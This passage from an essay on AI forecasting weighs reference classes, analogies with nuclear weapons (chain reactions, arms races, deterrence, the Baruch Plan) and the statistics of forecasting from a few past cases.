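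Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of future computing power kept rising at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Human engineers had produced the historical trend. If the researchers ran on computers, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of research. If one doubling took 18 months, the next would take 9 and the one after that 4.5, and all the doublings together would never take more than 36 months.

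Yudkowsky believed that progress would speed up, but he did not believe the figure of 36 months, since physical limits would intervene. The counterargument is that nobody can directly observe how hard it is to design better chips, so many difficulty curves fit the record, and some of them would cancel the gain from faster researchers. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he still thought they were better than extending a trend after its cause had changed.

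### Yudkowsky's similarity test

Yudkowsky also proposed that if the target differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. He gave an early version of this test in 2013 and stated it as a rule in 2021. He wrote that one warning sign of a class that is too loose is that everyone who tries the exercise finds a different class "obvious".

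A small table shows how the test works. The past cases here are steam, electricity and computers, and the features are only illustrations.

| Feature | Steam | Electricity | Computers | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People did all the inventing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rivals could copy it by taking one apart | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Households used it directly | no | yes | yes | yes |
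| Regulated local monopolies sold it | no | yes | no | no |
| It greatly raised demand for fuel or power | yes | yes | no | yes |

The answers about inventing come from Yudkowsky's observation that human brains of essentially the same design have produced all technological progress so far. The row on copying comes from a commenter on Hanson's 2008 post, who pointed out that a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

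The next step is to count mismatches. Steam, electricity and computers each differ from one another in two rows; for steam and electricity, these are the rows on households and monopolies. AI differs from each of the three in three rows. AI fails the test because it differs more from these cases than they do from each other, so a forecast from them is an analogy.

If the forecaster replaces the row on copying with "It runs on electricity," the answers are no for steam and yes for the other three. The average number of mismatches among the past cases rises from 2 to about 2.7, while the average between AI and those cases falls from 3 to about 2.3, so AI now passes the test. Changing a single answer in the original table can also change the result. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a forecaster could reasonably answer "yes" for AI in the row on copying. AI would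 then differ from each past case in two rows, and the test would end in a tie.

The count also weights all rows equally. Whether people do all the inventing could matter more for growth than the other four rows combined, while the role of local monopolies hardly matters. Weighting the rows requires some idea of what causes growth, so the test cannot replace causal reasoning. It still helps expose weak comparisons, because a forecaster who has to write down the features will notice if AI fails on nearly every plausible list.

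The difference between an outside view and an analogy is one of degree, as a common reply to the test points out, and no number of mismatches marks a sharp boundary. Even the forecast for Christmas shopping assumes that this year resembles earlier ones, and it requires a choice between the last ten years, all of adulthood and a whole lifetime. A new baby could make all three misleading. Hanson similarly described inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. But the size of the difference still matters, because the shopper has a good record of how much one year differs from the next, and nobody has such a record for AI and steam.

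### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that the term “outside view” was itself causing trouble. *Taboo “Outside View”* lists practices that people had come to call taking the outside view. Besides using reference classes, they included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears both on this list and on a matching list of inside views. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class.

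Kokotajlo worried that people trusted the other practices because reference classes have a good reputation. The experiments with students and shoppers support consulting the results of similar past tasks, but not dismissing strange ideas. A forecaster who says "people in my field exaggerate AI, so I will lower my estimate" is choosing the size of the correction by intuition and may be ignoring biases in the opposite direction. Kokotajlo recommended permanently dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead, for example "trend extrapolation" or "analogy".

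One later reviewer found this too absolute. The reviewer noted that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", but those words remain useful. Setting a word aside for a while can help people see what they mean by it, but they don't have to abandon it afterward. The reviewer would have asked people to consider a more specific term and to question others who said "outside view" without explaining it. Kokotajlo called this moderate version sensible but stood by the stronger one.

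Another reviewer agreed that the term had made Hanson's growth model sound better supported than it was, but kept using both words because they marked a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work, since people could relabel what they were doing as "reference class forecasting".

Some forecasters suggest saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", a smaller change that would deal with much of the problem by leaving room for other outside views. A forecaster who writes "on an outside view from steam, electricity and computers, AI will raise productivity slowly" also shows readers which cases to examine. Readers can then object to those cases, which is harder when the forecaster has said only that "the outside view" predicts slow change.

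### "But AI is different"

Forecasters who distrust all the available reference classes may decide that AI belongs in none. *But AI is Different* (2026), a post on an AI policy newsletter, criticizes this response. It begins with arguments that the risks of AI are overstated. One is that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years and so could control AI. Another is that humans and chimpanzees do not pursue a single goal, so AI may not either. A third is that AI's progress depends on building more computers, which limits how much AI can speed up its own progress. According to the post, people who fear AI answer each argument by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would be different.

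The post objects that no evidence can count against this answer, because it removes AI from every sample of past cases, assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and describes the future system so vaguely that it can differ from the past in whatever way the argument requires. The post blames this reasoning for the disagreement among well-informed people, some of whom put the risk at 1 percent and others at 50 percent. It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people should expect to do even worse when predicting an unprecedented system by argument alone.

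An AI agent called Luci replied under the article that the objection applies equally to the other side. If people understand history so poorly, they also cannot be sure that AI belongs with coerced populations or with past technologies. Luci concluded that the right response was wide uncertainty, which favors caution when the possible losses are very large.

Another commenter argued that a technology can be treated as an exception to its reference class if there is a clear account of how it could differ. On this view, past technologies may be a good guide to how fast AI spreads through the economy but are a poor guide to whether it will take over all the mental work that people do. Electricity and television did not take over that work, but nobody had a clear account of how they could have, whereas it is easy to describe how AI might.

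The objection therefore works best against people who say only that AI is different. Others can check the claim that AI is different because it can do AI research, for instance by measuring how much of that research AI does and whether progress speeds up as a result. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a claim of this kind in response to Narayanan and other writers who regard AI as a normal technology. It makes the testable prediction that AI will begin a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years.

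### Reporting more than one answer

A forecaster who cannot show that one class is right should give a forecast under each serious class. A class is serious if its members share a plausible cause and its inclusion rule does not depend on the outcome.

The forecaster should then name the differences that would make each answer wrong. For AI's effect on the economy, the result might look like this:

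| Reference class | Forecast for AI | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, electricity and computers | Productivity growth rises by about one percentage point for a decade | AI does most research itself, including research on AI |
| Past jumps in growth | The whole world economy speeds up many times over, and the gains spread widely | One developer keeps its methods secret and pulls far ahead, or AI speeds up only a few industries |
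| The origin of life and of human design | One self-improving AI pulls far ahead of everyone else | Each improvement makes the next one much harder to find |
| Failed predictions of a new world | Little changes | Growth statistics show a clear acceleration |

Some rows deserve more confidence than others. Taw's class is the least useful for this question because it contains beliefs about the future, not changes in the economy. Yudkowsky's class has only two members and supports no numerical forecast. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Hanson's class, since he doubts that anyone knows enough to predict that the economy will double in somewhere between a month and a year.

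Sometimes the serious reference classes agree, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. For example, if a company asks whether AI will change how its staff work within twenty years, both general-purpose technologies and past jumps in growth suggest that it will. When the classes disagree, a forecaster can average their answers but should also publish them separately, because an average of slow growth and explosive growth describes a future that neither class predicts.

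A useful forecast might therefore read: "If people still do most research in 2036, AI will probably add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth. If AI does most of it, the past jumps in growth become the better guide, and growth could be many times faster." Readers who disagree about the reference class can still use this forecast by watching how much research AI is doing.

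## Testing a likeness: the example of nuclear weapons

When only one past case bears on a question, a forecaster has no distribution of outcomes to consult and has to argue by analogy. For AI, that case is often nuclear weapons. Writers have used them to predict that AI will become powerful suddenly, that countries will race to build it, and that governments will or won't manage to control it. These predictions depend on different facts about nuclear weapons, so each needs its own test.

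### Why counting similarities fails

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures. He pointed out that, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) contrasts this weak argument with stronger ones and examines what makes them stronger.

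John Stuart Mill proposed counting shared properties. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he thought, the chance that they share another is about 0.9, provided that people already know a good deal about both. But a supporter of the comparison will add similarities to the list, and a critic will add differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, even though "has the same color as" and "has the same length as" obey the same logical rules. Yudkowsky's similarity test also depends too much on what is listed, since changing one row can reverse its result.

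The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in the 1960s. Horizontal relations are likenesses between the two cases, such as Earth's having a moon and Mars's having moons. Vertical relations are links within one case, above all causal ones. Reid gave several horizontal relations but no vertical one, because he had no reason to think that moons or rotation help to produce life. Hesse required that the analog contain a causal link and that the target lack nothing essential to that link. Scientists once learned a lot by reasoning about heat as if it were a fluid, for example, but the comparison failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

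Hesse's rule is too strict for some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth. But Franklin also proposed a test, writing "Let the experiment be made". Forecasters of AI can't run a trial AI takeoff, so they need a causal link more than Franklin did.

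The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's rule with two requirements. The forecaster must state how the shared features are connected to the predicted one in the analog. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. The question of life on Mars shows why this works better than counting similarities. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the extra similarity weakens the argument, and ancient Mars is the better candidate.

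Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and argues that particular facts about the target justify an analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew and joined the bright part, just as sunrise on Earth lights the mountaintops before the plains. He concluded that the moon had mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles. His conclusion was justified by the fact that the moving dark patches were shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Once Galileo had accepted that fact, he hardly needed the comparison with Earth and could have used a head turning beside a lantern instead. The moon's dark plains also looked like seas, but no such fact supported that comparison, and the plains contain no water.

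On this view, a forecaster improves an analogy by investigating the target. For example, friction in a pipe is easier to measure than heat loss, so engineers use a fluid's friction to predict how fast it loses heat. The rule, called the Reynolds analogy, is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Engineers tested the rule by experiment and found that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids.

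Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that analogy has no universal formula. But Norton's approach helps less when the shared fact is itself in doubt, as when someone asks whether AI research could feed on itself as nuclear fission does. Bartha's two requirements at least identify what to look for, though an analogy that meets them may show only that a hypothesis deserves investigation, not that it is probable.

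### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Governments have long argued from single cases, and historians have studied how well they do it. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the methods that Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials facing a new situation first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone offers an analogy, they list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. May advised further discussion unless they could name at least three likenesses and three differences. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption.

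Their main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Comparing a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade President Kennedy not to order the strike. His advisers dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

The 1965 decisions on Vietnam went worse. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews and declassified documents to test whether American leaders had reasoned from history or had only used it to justify themselves. Khong concluded that they had reasoned from it, using analogies to define the problem, judge the stakes and assess a policy's chances of success, morality and dangers.

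Three cases mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and American leaders concluded that giving way invites further aggression. In Korea, the United States had saved the South from a communist invasion, but China entered the war when American troops approached its border. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French. Under Secretary of State George Ball used the French case to argue against sending more troops, but his colleagues replied that France had been fighting a colonial war with a divided public.

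Korea had the most influence. It suggested that intervention could succeed but should have limits, which helps explain why President Johnson sent troops to the South and bombed the North gradually but did not invade it. Ball pointed out in 1964 that South Vietnam, unlike South Korea, had no stable government and had not faced an open invasion. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) similarly argues that outside communist powers directed the Korean War, while the war in Vietnam had local roots.

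In Hesse's terms, the two wars had strong horizontal likenesses because both countries were Asian and divided, with a communist north. The vertical relation differed, since driving an army back across a border ends an invasion but not an uprising that draws recruits from the villages. The warning about China was a different inference from the Korean War. It depended on China's wish to keep a hostile army away from its border, which applied in Vietnam too, and China did send engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam.

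Each of these analogs was a single case, and the political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from just one. One reason is that the forecaster may have the case wrong. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) used the history of the atomic bomb to argue that AI companies should guard their research. In the usual story, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a result showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists, misled by their own impure graphite, then turned to heavy water, whose scarcity crippled their program.

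The historian Mark Walker found from German records that a German scientist had spotted the impurity and told the army how to make sufficiently pure graphite. The army still preferred heavy water, mainly for economic reasons. This episode is poor evidence that AI companies should be secretive, because the causal link is doubtful even in the nuclear case. Secrecy may still be wise for them.

### A sudden jump in capability

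The first inference from nuclear weapons to AI is that a slow build-up can end in a sudden leap. The mechanism in the nuclear case is a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. After n rounds,

splits in round n = splits at the start × kⁿ

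The threshold is k = 1. After 1,000 rounds, a reaction that starts with 1,000 splits has almost died out if k is 0.99, but has grown to about 21 million splits per round if k is 1.01. In a bomb, k is close to 2 and a round lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 rounds can split roughly a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. That releases as much energy as about 17,000 tons of TNT.

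The proposed equivalent in AI is an intelligence explosion, where k is the number of further improvements of equal size that each improvement leads to. The process sustains itself if k is above 1, but needs constant help from human researchers if k is below 1. Yudkowsky has used Fermi's first reactor to illustrate the idea. Fermi's team added layer after layer of graphite and uranium without producing a lasting reaction, and then one more layer was enough.

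This argument meets Bartha's first requirement, because physicists understand the link between the threshold and the explosion very well. Whether it meets the second depends on how AI research compares with fission in two other ways. In uranium, k stays high until the explosion blows the material apart, but in AI research the easiest improvements may come first, and k could then fall back below 1. A round of AI research also differs in length from a round of fission. If k were 1.2 and each round of AI research took six months, the pace of improvement would double in a little under two years. If each round took a week, it would double in about a month.

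Fermi's reactor shows that crossing the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction isn't enough to produce a jump. In December 1942 it reached a k of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes. The team let it reach about half a watt and shut it down. The first bombs stand out among AI Impacts' historical jumps because they combined a high k with extremely short rounds of fission and the vast energy stored in the nucleus.

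The nuclear case is therefore a good reason to look for a threshold in AI research, but it can't be used to estimate the probability that AI will jump. Fermi's team had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and knew roughly which layer would start the reaction. Nobody has measured k for AI research nearly as precisely. To predict a jump, a forecaster needs two estimates that nuclear history can't provide: how much each improvement helps with the next, and how long each round takes.

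### An arms race

The second inference is that rival countries will race to build powerful AI. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a German bomb drove the early American effort. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the American project continued. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

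The race happened because leaders believed that whoever got the bomb first would gain a decisive advantage, and because they could not see how far their rivals had come. Such a race could start even if the rival was not close. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, point out that the United States twice overestimated a rival, first when it misjudged Germany's progress toward a bomb and again in the late 1950s, when Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

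AI meets both conditions. Many officials in Washington and Beijing think that leadership in AI will bring lasting military and economic power, and companies keep their strongest systems and methods secret. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. The likeness matters here because the cause is a belief held by leaders, and people can hold that belief about technologies as different as a bomb that destroys cities and an AI system that writes software.

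The known differences mostly strengthen the prediction. Governments built the first atomic bombs, which had no market, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and compete for customers. These companies would hurry even if no government feared a rival. Some people also infer that the race would end if the governments could reassure each other. This difference weakens that inference, because a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop two American companies from competing.

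### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers also expect AI rivals to hold each other in check, as the nuclear powers did. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that saw a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, through cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centers if necessary. Knowing this, no country would try to gain dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists and advise governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on how they would respond to particular actions and by building data centers far from cities.

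The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. That depended on weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. AI does not share this mechanism, because data centers are large, fixed and easy to damage, and the proposal depends on that vulnerability.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, object to the comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas the AI version would require a country to strike a rival that had attacked nobody, because of what the rival might soon build. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may miss a real breakthrough, in which case the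 threat fails, or react to one that has not happened and start a needless conflict.

These objections undermine the parallel with mutual assured destruction, but sabotage could still work for other reasons. Attacks on nuclear programs are closer analogs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Iraq could rebuild out of sight. A country whose AI projects were sabotaged could likewise spread its work over smaller, hidden or better protected sites, though the largest projects would be hard to hide. One raid is thin evidence, but it bears more directly on the proposal than the Cold War standoff does.

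### International control

The third inference is about control, and people draw opposite lessons from the nuclear case. Some cite the treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, while others cite the failure of the American Baruch Plan of 1946.

The plan began as a report by a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal. The committee doubted that inspectors alone could stop cheating, since the same uranium and many of the same plants could supply either power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. If a country then opened its own mine or seized a plant, the others would have a clear warning.

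Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added the condition that no country could veto its own punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

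*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of this period, finds that radical schemes to control a very dangerous technology can gain broad support, even from governments that would normally reject them, but that such support may be "tenuous and cynical". Secrecy probably made good policy harder, and officials muddled through more than they followed a strategy. Stalin had ordered his own nuclear program months before Baruch spoke. While the talks went on, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll and passed a law that stopped it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain.

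International control depends on whether countries can detect cheating and, separately, on whether they are willing to agree. The Baruch Plan failed because countries would not agree, even though cheating would have been fairly easy to detect. Bomb material is scarce, and making it takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide. That helped inspectors enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, once the superpowers wanted it.

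AI shares these advantages only in part. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, so governments could find most very large new projects. But Makrehchi (2025) stresses in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that fission requires rare materials and complex plants, while others can spread an AI model cheaply once its developer releases it, perhaps too fast for treaties to keep up.

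The amount of computing an inspector has to look for also shrinks. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to about 1/180 of the original amount in five years. The uranium needed for a bomb has not shrunk in this way. A limit on large data centers could therefore delay a dangerous capability, but would have to become stricter every year to prevent it.

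Neustadt and May's first three lists help to separate these points:

- **Known:** Few companies make the best chips, and very large data centers are visible.
- **Unclear:** Inspectors may or may not be able to tell what a chip is computing, and nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system will need in five years.
- **Presumed:** The United States and China each fear an uncontrolled AI more than they fear the other's lead.

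The third item matters most for willingness, and the talks of 2026 offer some evidence about it. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI guardrails in the spring but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Days later the leaders agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

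The US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Trump described a shared interest in superintelligence but no detailed discussion of what the word means. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

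So far this is much less than Baruch proposed. Chip limits use a scarce material to slow a rival, but one country imposes them on another, and they put nothing under joint control. The incident channel is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A hotline works because both sides fear an accident or a misunderstanding, and neither has to admit inspectors or give anything up. The United States and China have the same reason to want a channel for AI. The talks therefore fit the expectation that rivals will accept modest measures like these before they accept limits on what they build. They provide little evidence about whether such limits will follow, since the hotline is only one case of a channel that came before a treaty.

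### Which inferences survive

| Inference from nuclear weapons | Mechanism in the nuclear case | Does AI share it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities will jump suddenly | A self-sustaining reaction with very short rounds and a vast store of energy | Perhaps the feedback, but the rounds are far longer | Worth investigating, but no basis for a probability |
| Countries will race | Fear that a rival's lead would be decisive, with poor information about the rival | Yes, with commercial competition as well | Survives |
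| Mutual threats will keep the peace | Weapons that survive a first strike | No, because data centers are easy to damage | Fails |
| Governments can control it through scarce materials | Rare bomb material and visible plants | In part for large new projects, no for copied models | Survives in a weaker form |
| Rivals will reject full international control at first | Each side wants the other to give up its advantage first | Apparently | Survives as weak evidence |

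The comparison with nuclear weapons is used to argue both that AI's abilities will jump suddenly, as if at a critical mass, and that AI rivals will race as the nuclear powers did in the 1940s. Evidence for or against one argument does not settle the other. The forecaster should therefore replace "AI is like nuclear weapons" with a claim that others can check, such as "Governments that cannot see a rival's progress will overestimate it, as the United States did in 1939 and in the late 1950s." Good information about the rival's projects would then be a reason to think a race less likely.

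## What two, three or four cases can show

A forecaster with one analog can only argue about causes. With two or more comparable cases, the forecaster can also calculate how wide the range of a forecast based on them has to be. The calculation is different for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a technology set off a financial bubble, and for quantities, such as how many years it took to spread.

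### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose three past technologies all set off financial bubbles, and a forecaster wants to know how likely AI is to do the same. "Three out of three, so 100 percent" is clearly too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same problem by asking how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession is:

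chance that the next case has the feature = (cases with the feature + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)

For three out of three, this gives 4/5, or 80 percent.

The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance p of having the feature, and that before seeing any cases the forecaster considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that three cases all have the feature is p³, so after seeing three such cases the forecaster weights each value of p by p³, which favors higher values. The weighted average of p is then 1/5 ÷ 1/4, or 4/5.

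Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, as Laplace's rule does, has the same effect as starting with two imaginary cases, one with the feature and one without. This is a Beta(1, 1) prior. More generally, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as *a* imaginary cases with the feature and *b* without it. A skeptic who notes that most new technologies never cause a bubble might start from Beta(1, 9), which gives a 10 percent chance before any real cases. After the same three bubbles, the skeptic's estimate is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 3), or 4/13, about 31 percent.

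| Cases with the feature | Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | Skeptic, Beta(1, 9) | Exact 95 percent interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| none seen yet | 50 percent | 10 percent | 0 to 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 75 percent | 25 percent | 0.16 to 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 80 percent | 31 percent | 0.29 to 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 83 percent | 36 percent | 0.40 to 1 |
| 35 of 35 | 97 percent | 80 percent | 0.90 to 1 |

The last column uses no prior and lists the values of p that are consistent with the data. For three cases, the lower limit is 0.29, the value at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5 percent of the time (p³ = 0.025). The upper limit is 1, because three out of three is what we would see if p were 1. So the three bubbles are consistent with a technology that causes a bubble less than a third of the time and with one that always does.

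Most of the gap between 80 and 31 percent comes from the priors, since both forecasters saw the same cases. The skeptic would need to see 35 bubbles in 35 cases to reach the 80 percent that Laplace's rule gives after three. The result also depends on how firmly the skeptic holds the starting estimate. Beta(0.1, 0.9), Beta(1, 9) and Beta(2, 18) all start at 10 percent, but after three bubbles they give 78, 31 and 22 percent.

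Three out of three is strong evidence against a very low rate. If the rate p were 0.1, that result would happen only once in a thousand tries. It is much weaker evidence for a high rate over a moderate one, because it is only about 3.4 times as likely when p is 0.9 as when p is 0.6.

People who choose different priors often disagree about the reference class. Someone who starts at 50 percent may be thinking of technologies as important as steam, while someone who starts at 10 percent is thinking of all new technologies. As with reference classes, the forecaster should report the answer under more than one prior. The arithmetic doesn't help if the forecaster remembered the three technologies because of their bubbles, since all three were then certain to have had one.

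### Measured outcomes

For a quantity, the forecaster can calculate a predictive interval, the range in which the next case should fall with a stated probability, given the cases seen:

interval = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The number of cases is n, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the next case's own distance from the true mean, and 1/n allows for error in estimating that mean. The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n and the probability the forecaster wants. It allows for error in s, because a few cases can lie close together by luck.

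For a 95 percent interval, the numbers are:

| Cases | t | √(1 + 1/n) | Distance from the mean to either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 1.22 | 15.6 × s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.15 | 5.0 × s |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.12 | 3.6 × s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.05 | 2.4 × s |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 2.1 × s |

Suppose three similar medicines took 8, 10 and 12 years to reach patients. Their mean is 10 and s is 2, so the interval for a fourth is 10 ± 9.9 years, or from about a month to about 20 years. The common rule of thumb, "mean plus or minus two standard deviations", would give 6 to 14 years, but with three cases such a range contains the next case only about 77 percent of the time.

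The formula assumes that the past cases and the new one are independent draws from one normal distribution, or bell curve. Three cases are too few to check whether the distribution is normal. A bell curve also allows negative values, but a waiting time can't be negative. Forecasters often avoid this problem by taking logarithms, which treats a doubling and a halving as equally large changes. The interval for the fourth medicine then runs from 3.6 to 27 years. Logarithms matter even more for growth modes, because their doubling times differ far more widely.

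If the forecaster knew only the medicines that took 8 and 12 years, the interval on the logarithmic scale would run from about six weeks to about 850 years. People reject the idea that a medicine could take 850 years because they know about other medicines. Two cases alone give almost no information about how much a third could differ.

Three cases give much better information about the middle of the range than about its ends. On the original scale, the interval that should contain the fourth medicine half the time is only 8.1 to 11.9 years. But much of the argument about AI concerns outcomes far from the middle, such as an economy that doubles within weeks.

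A simpler check works for any smooth distribution. If the fourth case comes from the same process as the first three, it has a 1 in 4 chance of being the largest and a 1 in 4 chance of being the smallest, because each case is equally likely to hold either position. It therefore has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three. A forecaster would need 39 past cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent. With only three, "it has never happened that fast before" is a weak objection.

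### When one case leads to the next

The usual analogs for AI are not independent of each other. Industry made electricity possible by supplying the engines and metalwork for generators, and electricity made computing possible. If one of these technologies spread slowly because factories were slow to reorganize, the next probably had to spread through the same factories and habits.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with an effective sample size:

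effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two cases, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With three cases and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5, so the average of the three is only as reliable as the average of 1.5 independent cases. Twenty technologies of the same kind would be equivalent to only 1.9 independent cases, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because three cases are too few to measure their own correlation.

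If the older technologies are not independent, the effect on a forecast for AI depends on whether AI shares the influences that connect them. If AI shares them to the same degree, they push all four cases in the same direction, and the interval of 5.0 × s is still correct. If AI doesn't share them, the three past cases resemble one another more than they resemble AI, so s is too small. With a correlation of 0.5 between the past cases, the forecaster should then use about 7.9 × s.

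AI runs on computers and electricity, and the firms adopting it have to reorganize much as earlier firms did, so there is reason to group it with the older technologies. But people did all the inventing in those earlier cases, which may not be true with AI. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon do most research should use the wider interval, if the past cases are useful at all.

### Why a more elaborate model doesn't help

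Forecasters often have plenty of data within each case but few cases, as Comin and Hobijn did with their records of technologies in many countries. A hierarchical model is designed for such data. It gives each technology its own typical value, treats those values as draws from a wider distribution, and estimates that distribution's average and spread. A forecaster of AI most needs the spread, because it shows how far a new technology could differ from the old ones.

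A few cases also can't show the spread, however many countries adopted each one. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrated this with experiments at eight schools that coached students for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The section scores ran from 200 to 800 points, and a spread of more than about 100 points between the schools' coaching effects would have been unrealistic. Gelman first used a prior that treated every spread as equally likely. With all eight schools, the model put most of the probability on spreads below 20 points.

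With only the first three schools, the same model gave substantial probability to implausibly large spreads. The data couldn't exclude small spreads either, since a hierarchical model can never rule out that the groups are all alike. The model would not have produced a usable answer with only one or two schools.

Gelman fixed the three-school model with a prior that made spreads far above 25 points unlikely. The 25 came from knowledge of the test, not from the three schools' data. He advised against relying on the flat prior with fewer than about five groups. By the time of his 2018 blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he had moved to another default, which makes very large spreads even less likely.

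If a forecaster fits such a model to steam, electricity and computers, the answer will therefore depend heavily on how much the forecaster assumes technologies can differ. The model is still useful if it makes the forecaster state that assumption. A teacher knows roughly how much a coaching course can achieve, but the disagreement about AI is over how much it can achieve.

### How long to wait for a matching day

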